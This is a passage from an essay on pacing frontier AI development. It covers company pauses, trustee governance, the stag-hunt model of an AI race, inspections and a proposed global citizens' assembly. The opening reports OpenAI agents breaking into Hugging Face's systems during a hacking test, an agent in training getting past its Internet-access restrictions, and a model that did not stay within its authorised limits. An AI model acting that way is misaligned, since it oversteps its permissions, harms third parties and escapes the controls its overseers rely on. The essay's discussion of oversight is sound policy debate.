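OpenAI, by contrast, paused some of its work in 2026. In July its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had ordered a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning, or training by reward, that prepared its latest models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

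In September an OpenAI agent in training got past restrictions on its Internet access. OpenAI stopped that training run and announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

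These pauses are better evidence of restraint than a written promise. But the first came after an attack on another company, whereas Anthropic's abandoned pledge was meant to prevent harm. OpenAI announced the pauses as its own decisions and said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. A company in Hugging Face's position would have a strong claim to be consulted on whether those safeguards were good enough.

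Pausing would be harder for Anthropic now than when it made its pledge. It has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal. That is about 13 years of revenue at the rate of its latest quarter. Anthropic must pay for many of its cloud contracts whether or not it uses the computers, so a pause would save it little money.

But only $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months, and Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the listing raised more. It could afford to stop training for several months. If it stopped for several years, the trustees would have to weigh humanity's interests against the company's survival.

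In a September 2026 essay urging the industry to slow down, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting independent evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to thezvi, Anthropic keeps its commitment in its prospectus but treats other steps to slow development as ones the whole industry must take together.

Embedded evaluators could supply the technical knowledge that Anthropic's trustees lack, if they can report to the trustees without an executive's permission. The evaluators would still have no vote on a release. Chief executives made both pledges, and their successors could withdraw them unless a contract or law prevented it.

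Later that month six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. Self-policing was the companies' own idea, and the Associated Press used the term in its headline, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

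Anthropic's board already has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, according to The Standard. The accord has some connection to the public because an elected president took part in it, but voters had no direct say in what the companies promised.

### Trustees or representatives

Anthropic's argument about externalities supports a stronger conclusion than Anthropic drew. If the public bears costs it never agreed to, the natural remedy is to let the public choose some of the decision-makers. Anthropic's board instead chose a group of experts, who now select the group's new members themselves.

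Expert trustees can read confidential test results, meet at short notice and spend years learning how the company works. They also don't need to win votes, so they can resist popular demands for a risky product. Morley and colleagues compare the way trustees are chosen to the way hospital directors are, since both often appoint their own successors. But a dissatisfied patient can sometimes choose another hospital, while people who never use Claude may still suffer from a catastrophe it causes. A group that picks its own members may also keep choosing people with the same blind spots, and nobody outside the group can vote them out.

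The Collective Intelligence Project listed several alternatives, including cooperatives. In a cooperative owned by an AI model's users, each member would have one vote, however much they had invested. This would give many more people a say. However, users benefit from a permissive model, while many of the people exposed to its misuse are not users and would have no vote. Low turnout could be another problem. If 100 million people could vote and 1% did, an organised group could win with 500,001 votes.

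Training a frontier model costs far more than most cooperatives could raise from their members, but outside investors will evidently supply enormous sums without control if they expect a large enough profit. They paid $81.3 billion for Anthropic shares that cannot outvote the founders or the trust. They would probably invest less if their returns were strictly capped, so a developer may find it easier to give votes to the public than to give it the profits.

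Publicly elected directors would represent non-users as well, but someone would have to decide who could vote. An American election would leave out most of the people the models affect, and no institution exists to run a worldwide one.

A large business can operate with directors whom shareholders did not choose, as German companies do. In those with more than 2,000 employees, workers elect half of the supervisory board, though the shareholders' side can break a tie. In an AI company, worker directors would be a poor substitute for directors who represent the public. When OpenAI's employees used their power to restore their chief executive in 2023, their own shares were at stake.

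A more practical place to start is a mixed trust, in which a panel chosen by lottery would interview qualified candidates and name two of Anthropic's five trustees. Those two could not outvote the others, but they would see the same documents and could publish a dissent. The trustees had a seat to fill in October 2026. They could try this with one seat without amending anything, because they already choose new members and could agree to accept the panel's candidate.

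## A citizens' assembly on the pace of frontier AI

A panel chosen by lottery could name a trustee or two at one AI company but would have no further influence. In September 2026, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, made a much larger proposal in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. They call for a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both the leading AI laboratories and national governments.

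Landemore has long believed that including many people improves a group's judgement. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) already recommended sortition for AI. In an article on the website Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas also suggested that a citizens' assembly join or replace the appointed members of OpenAI's board. The 2026 proposal addresses a harder problem, because no company or country can set the pace of frontier AI alone.

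### Calls to slow down

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter came out at the end of July 2026. By late September, according to Landemore and Tang, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had called on Washington to back an international slowdown. Also in September, Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models for about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals, but according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), he worried that a race pushes teams to skip oversight steps.

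On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, shared safety standards among laboratories in democratic countries and, where possible, coordination with China. Amodei thinks regulation of every American frontier company would work best, but wants voluntary coordination in the meantime because laws take time to pass.

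Amodei also argued that a slowdown can't delay democratic laboratories by more than America's lead over China, because Chinese projects would then pull ahead. If the lead were eight months, American companies could spend up to eight months on extra safety work. He therefore wants the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, which would lengthen the lead and allow more time for safety work. But the restrictions give China less reason to trust an American offer to slow down together.

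The replies were discouraging. President Trump called the warnings exaggerated, and his adviser David Sacks told the companies they were free to slow down on their own. China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition". Sam Altman of OpenAI supported Amodei but stressed pacing does not mean stopping.

The American public seems more willing. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls in which 55% to 77% of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Differences in wording probably account for some of the range. Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls indicate only broadly how people would judge particular proposals. An assembly would have time to ask someone who wants AI to slow down whether she would accept a two-year wait for a new cancer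 drug, which she may never have considered.

A slowdown also need not cover all AI. In an interview published as SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang compared AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. She thinks translation should keep accelerating and developers should move computing power from the least understood systems to uses known to be safe.

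### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma

Landemore and Tang see a race among companies within the United States, nested inside a race between the United States and China. American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against regulating the domestic one.

Landemore and Tang think such a race is closer to a *stag hunt* than to the *prisoner's dilemma* many people assume it is. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The stag hunt is named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which a group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Each could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Nobody prefers the hare, so a hunter leaves only if he expects someone else to leave.

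Suppose two governments can each pace or race, with these payoffs:

| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The US paces** | 4 each | US 0, China 3 |
| **The US races** | US 3, China 0 | 2 each |

If the US believes that China will pace with probability *p*, its expected payoffs are

$$\text{pace: } 4p \qquad\qquad \text{race: } 3p + 2(1-p) = 2 + p$$

Pacing is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3. A government that puts the chance at 60% expects 2.4 from pacing and 2.6 from racing, so it races. China reasons the same way. Both can end up with 2 when they could have had 4, even if neither wants to win at the other's expense.

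In this game, trust is enough. If each side comes to believe the other is more than two-thirds likely to pace, both will pace, and neither will have a reason to cheat. With more players the requirement is stricter, because pacing fails if even one defects. If five companies face these payoffs and decide independently, each needs to be about 90% confident that each of the other four will pace, since 0.9⁴ is roughly two thirds.

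If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for every *p*. Even a government that is certain its rival will pace gets 5 by racing and only 4 by pacing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so reassuring a government that its rival will pace raises its expected payoff from racing and never makes pacing the better choice.

The right number depends largely on how dangerous people think the technology is. Suppose winning alone is worth 6 if the AI turns out to be safe and nothing if it causes a disaster. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at one half values racing alone at 3, and someone who puts it at one in six values it at 5. They could agree about everything else and still be playing different games. If only one government values racing alone at 5, that government will race, and the other will have to race too.

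There is good evidence that some American leaders think in terms of a prisoner's dilemma. According to Hendrix, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces part of the Biden administration's chip policy to a similar belief, that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence would gain irreversible dominance. Two very different administrations acted on such claims, even if politicians may make them for effect. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead could ruin everyone, including the leader. They may be right, but the stag hunt describes a government's choices only if that government believes this.

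Their proposal can withstand this objection better than their choice of game suggests, because inspections change the payoffs as well as reassuring each side. Suppose racing alone is worth 5, but inspectors catch a secret racer half the time, early enough for the other side to start racing too. The racer then gets 2 or 5 with equal probability, an average of 3.5, and the side that paced gets 2 or 0, an average of 1. Pacing is now worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) and racing 3.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so pacing is again the better choice once *p* exceeds two thirds.

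Good inspections can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma back into a stag hunt without a world government. With these payoffs, inspectors must catch more than one in three racers before the lead becomes decisive. If a country could gain permanent dominance within a few weeks, discovering the breach after three months would be too late.

Inspectors also need something to measure. On ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred "pacing" to "pause" as a goal. Inspectors can probably verify how much computing power a company uses more easily than how capable its next model will be, so an agreement should start with computing power.

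### What an assembly would add to inspections

Landemore and Tang say that assurance requires verification and a witness all parties find credible. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could do some of the verification. But the companies engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds the evaluators apply, so the results can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

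An assembly could fill that gap by setting the thresholds itself and hearing the evaluators' reports. The evaluators would measure, for instance, how often a model escapes its restrictions in tests, and the assembly would decide what rate is too high. That would make it harder for a company to relax a threshold just before its own model crossed it.

Whether the US and Chinese governments would trust the assembly depends on who sits in it. If 100 seats were allocated by world population, China and India would have about 17 or 18 each and the United States would have 4. American officials might ask why they should accept limits from a body that is 96% foreign. Giving the US and China equal numbers would make the assembly easier for American officials to accept, but its membership would no longer reflect the world's population.

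Independence from governments is harder to arrange than independence from companies. Organisers can refuse money from AI laboratories and exclude their employees, but they can't ensure that a member from an authoritarian country can travel, speak freely and vote against her government's position without consequences at home. Secret ballots and anonymous participation would help, though both make it harder for outsiders to check who took part.

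### How a lottery fills the seats

Most assemblies choose their members in two stages. Organisers first send invitations to a random sample of addresses or phone numbers, and most people ignore them. The organisers then hold a second lottery among those who accept, with a fixed number of places for each group.

Suppose 1,000 people accept an invitation, of whom 600 have university degrees, in a country where 30% of adults do. To fill 100 seats, the organisers draw 30 people from the 600 graduates and 70 from the other 400. Each graduate has a 5% chance of a seat, and everyone else has a 17.5% chance. The assembly then matches the country on education, but the draw can't correct for every difference between people who accept an invitation and people who don't. Paying members and covering childcare reduces those differences.

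The members then read about the subject and hear from experts and campaigners with opposing views. They question the speakers, discuss the evidence at small tables with a facilitator, draft recommendations and vote. Tang explains that in Taiwan's 2024 assembly, participants had to convince the nine other people at their table before an idea could go further.

DemocracyNext's *AI governance* recommends seeking common ground that a supermajority supports, which also protects against a sample that is unrepresentative by chance. If half the population supports a pause, the chance that a random assembly of 100 starts with 75 or more supporters is less than one in a million. A 75% vote would therefore be good evidence that members had changed their minds, that the public already leaned strongly that way, or that the sample was not random.

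No address list covers the whole world, so the organisers of the 2021 Global Assembly on climate had a computer pick 100 points on a map, with more populated places more likely to come up. Local organisations near each point recruited candidates, and a second lottery chose 100 members from among them. But 100 seats are few for eight billion people. A group that makes up 1% of humanity, about the size of Germany's population, would have a 37% chance of getting no seat in a simple random draw. In an assembly of 1,000, the group would almost certainly get at least one.

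### What governments did with earlier assemblies

| Assembly | Members | Outcome | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, on abortion (2016–17) | 99 citizens and a judge as chair | 64% voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons | 66% of voters repealed the constitutional ban in 2018 |
| France, on climate (2019–20) | 150 | 149 proposals | The president rejected three, and Parliament passed weaker versions of many others |
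| Global Assembly, on climate (2021) | 100 | A declaration | Members presented it at the UN climate summit, where nobody had to respond |

Ireland is advocates' favorite example. Its parliament told the government in advance to respond to every recommendation the citizens' assembly made, and to give a date for any referendum it agreed to hold. The assembly spent five weekends on abortion. A parliamentary committee then studied its recommendations, and the government held a referendum. The assembly had no power to change the law, but politicians who had avoided the subject for decades could no longer claim that the public wasn't ready to discuss it.

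Despite this success, assemblies do not reliably predict how the public will vote. A later Irish assembly recommended changing what the constitution says about family and care. The government weakened the assembly's wording on care, and in March 2024 voters rejected both resulting amendments by large majorities.

President Macron promised to pass on the French convention's proposals "without a filter", but then rejected three of them, including a tax on dividends and a lower speed limit on motorways. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of assemblies, puts the share of proposals that France implemented at 60%, but the convention's members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. The 60% figure depends on what counts as implementing a proposal. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights on routes that take up to four hours by train,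 but the law covered only routes that take up to two and a half.

Citizens' assemblies are inexpensive by government standards. France's convention cost more than €5 million, and Ireland's assembly cost less even though it covered five subjects. A global assembly would need more for travel and interpretation, but its cost would still be tiny compared with what AI companies spend on computing.

The 2021 Global Assembly showed that people from very different countries could deliberate together online. But no government had promised to act on its declaration, and it is hard to name a decision that the declaration changed. The organisers have since tried to build something more lasting. In *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) describe the creation of a permanent global assembly that would begin with climate, and propose one for AI.

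Assemblies on AI have so far been national, local or corporate. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) lists a civic assembly in Snohomish and "common ground" panels in Utah. Meta, where Rose used to work, developed a series of public forums with Stanford University, and other companies have since joined. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, reports that assemblies on democratic expression in Canada recommended a digital services regulator and an ombudsperson's office. A 2024 government bill included similar bodies but lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

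Rose argues that lasting institutions for public input produce better policy and restore trust. His example is Taiwan, where trust rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 as Tang and others introduced new digital methods. But Taiwan also elected a new president in between and handled the first months of Covid unusually well, and either could explain much of the increase.

### The Geneva dialogue and the Citizens' Track

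The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. The Dialogue works alongside a scientific panel of 40 researchers that all 193 member states agreed to establish. Finlay (2026), who helped lead one of the sessions, explains in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* that the panel gathers evidence and the Dialogue turns it into direction for policymakers. Neither can order a government or company to do anything.

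Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that governments were the only group of participants in Geneva to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety. The United States took part only at working level, and its speaker emphasised adoption and economic growth. The EU's speaker warned against a race to the bottom.

The governments' ranking is a reason to doubt that a global assembly would vote for a slowdown. Many countries have few AI researchers or data centres and want more of the technology. Their citizens might decide that a delay protects people who already have good hospitals at the expense of people who don't. Or they might be more cautious than their governments, as the other groups in Geneva were. Landemore and Tang can't know in advance what the assembly would decide, and it would have little value if they could.

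The Citizens' Track on AI campaigns to give the public a permanent place in this process. About 30 organisations support it, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The campaign aims to connect global deliberation with community assemblies, in which local people discuss how AI affects them. At the end of July it published recommendations for the next Dialogue, and in September it held workshops in San Francisco and Washington to design a toolkit for communities.

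Connected by Data, the campaign's interim secretariat, had earlier helped set out five options for global deliberation. One was an independent global assembly. Another, according to Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024), was a "deliberative review", in which public panels discuss scientific reports, or prepare for a summit and send delegates to it. The review would be easier to start with than the assembly, since the UN panel already produces a report and the Dialogue already has an agenda. It would also let organisers practise running a worldwide lottery before anyone relied on the result.

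### Speed, secrets and technical knowledge

Assemblies are slow. Ireland's began discussing abortion in November 2016, and the referendum took place 18 months later. An AI company can release several models in that time. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), Landemore says she prefers a global assembly that meets in person but accepts that there may not be time for one.

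Her faster alternative is to ask people through the chatbots they already use. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late* quotes her argument that no government or broadcaster has ever had two-way contact with so many people at once. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and Meta AI reported a similar number. But the companies would be using persuasive models to ask the public whether to restrict those companies. An outside body would have to write the questions and check the conversations. People who don't use chatbots would still need another way to take part.

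A permanent assembly, like the one in Paris, avoids some of the delay because its members have already learned the subject when a new question arrives. But no assembly can respond in time to an AI system that is already breaking into other computers. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* (2026) describes the conflict between responding quickly and keeping public authority within limits the public has accepted. The assembly could set those limits beforehand by deciding which events justify a pause and who may order one. A named official would then order the pause at once, and it would end after, say, 30 days unless the assembly renewed it.

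The same forum post is more sceptical about letting assemblies diagnose technical incidents. The work needs specialised knowledge, and explaining exactly how a model caused harm could help someone repeat it. Companies will also want to protect their trade secrets. Assembly members could decide whether development should continue without most of this information. They need to know that a model crossed a threshold and how sure the inspectors are, but not how to make it do so again.

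Tang would find this secrecy uncomfortable, because she wants every check on AI to be open and verifiable. The more inspectors keep secret, the more the assembly has to trust their summaries. A reasonable compromise would be to let a few members, drawn by lot, see the confidential evidence and tell the others whether the summaries are fair.

Advocates have a good precedent for ordinary people's ability to understand the subject. In 1976 Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory for research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different species. The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, feared a plague. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) recounts how the city set up a review board that included a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. After months of hearings, the board allowed the research to go ahead with safeguards similar to those that scientists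 had proposed. Biotechnology companies later clustered in Cambridge, which the article attributes to the city's clear rules.

The two big universities nearby surely helped as well. Unlike the proposed assembly, the board was picked by city officials and dealt with one kind of research in one place, and the city suspended the riskier experiments while it met. The suspension is the most important difference because it gave Harvard's scientists a reason to want a decision, whereas an AI company that keeps working during the deliberations has a reason to want more hearings. An assembly on AI should have a deadline, and at least the riskiest training should wait until it decides.

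### Who runs the assembly, and who is left out

Whoever organises an assembly chooses the question, the speakers and the briefing material. The same 100 people could make different recommendations if they were asked "How long should the pause last?" instead of "Should there be a pause?" Advocates usually point to balanced panels of advisers and members' freedom to call their own witnesses. Both safeguards are useful, but members can't ask for evidence they don't know exists. For an assembly on the pace of AI, a company that opposes a slowdown and a group that supports one should each be able to name speakers and publish objections to the briefing.

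The lottery also needs checking. In 2018 it emerged that a recruiter for Ireland's assembly had found seven replacement members through personal contacts. They joined after the vote on abortion, so they could not have affected it, but this happened in a well-funded national process under close scrutiny. A worldwide assembly would depend on dozens of local recruiters, many in places where few journalists would notice such a problem.

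Some critics object to the whole method. The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?*, a review of Landemore's latest book, accuses her of trying to rescue democracy by "wringing the democracy out of it". Members chosen by lot don't have to face voters afterwards, as elected politicians do. If a global assembly of 1,000 makes a disastrous decision, the other eight billion people can't vote its members out. The criticism applies mainly to Landemore's plan to replace elections, but it would also apply to an assembly on AI whose decisions were final.

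*AI and Democratic Publics* recommends that researchers pay less attention to sortition and deliberation and more to the lasting publics that shape collective behaviour. This fits what happened in 2026, when, according to guests on ChinaTalk, people angry about data centres joined with people worried about dangerous AI and got politicians' attention in a way that no consultation had. A movement can keep up the pressure for years, but it can't easily work out the terms of an agreement, and it has no reason to include people who disagree with it. A movement and a citizens' assembly could help each other if the movement demanded that governments hold the assembly and then respond to it.

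In *Conversation with OpenAI*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang explains that random samples give stable results but people who aren't chosen need other ways to contribute. The community assemblies of the Citizens' Track are one such way. A simple test of whether these assemblies matter would be to require the global assembly to discuss any proposal that enough of them support.

### Making anyone obey

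An assembly has no power of enforcement, but Landemore and Tang don't think it needs a global authority behind it. In the stag hunt they describe, each side keeps its promise because it wants the shared reward and can see that the others are still cooperating. That is a good answer if both governments already prefer a shared slowdown, but if one doesn't, the assembly's findings will only help the other decide when to start racing.

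Companies are easier to bind than countries. The ChinaTalk guests doubted that any arrangement for pacing AI development would survive without legislation. The United States could pass a law that forbids training above a certain scale without an evaluator's approval, and let the assembly set the conditions for approval. Frazier's council on AI constitutions would instead rely on companies' desire for federal contracts. That might be enough to influence how a chatbot behaves, but a company that expects to build the most powerful technology in history may be willing to give up some of those contracts rather than slow down.

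Employees have power too, as OpenAI's board discovered when most of the staff threatened to leave in 2023. *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026) describes a recent open letter in which Yoshua Bengio asks workers at frontier AI companies to consider quitting. Few people will give up valuable shares because of a letter. More might do so if their employer broke a public promise to respect an assembly's limits, because they could point to a clear breach that their colleagues had also seen.

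None of these methods applies to laboratories in China, and an American law would not reassure the Chinese government unless Chinese inspectors could check that companies were obeying it. A realistic first agreement would therefore be narrow. The two governments could let inspectors monitor the largest training runs in both countries, and let an assembly decide what level of risk should trigger a joint pause. Each government would keep the right to leave if the other cheated.

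Before the assembly meets, the two governments should commit to answering every recommendation, as Ireland's government did. They would have to accept that the assembly might recommend a longer pause than they want, or no pause at all. Neither has yet offered to respond to the recommendations.
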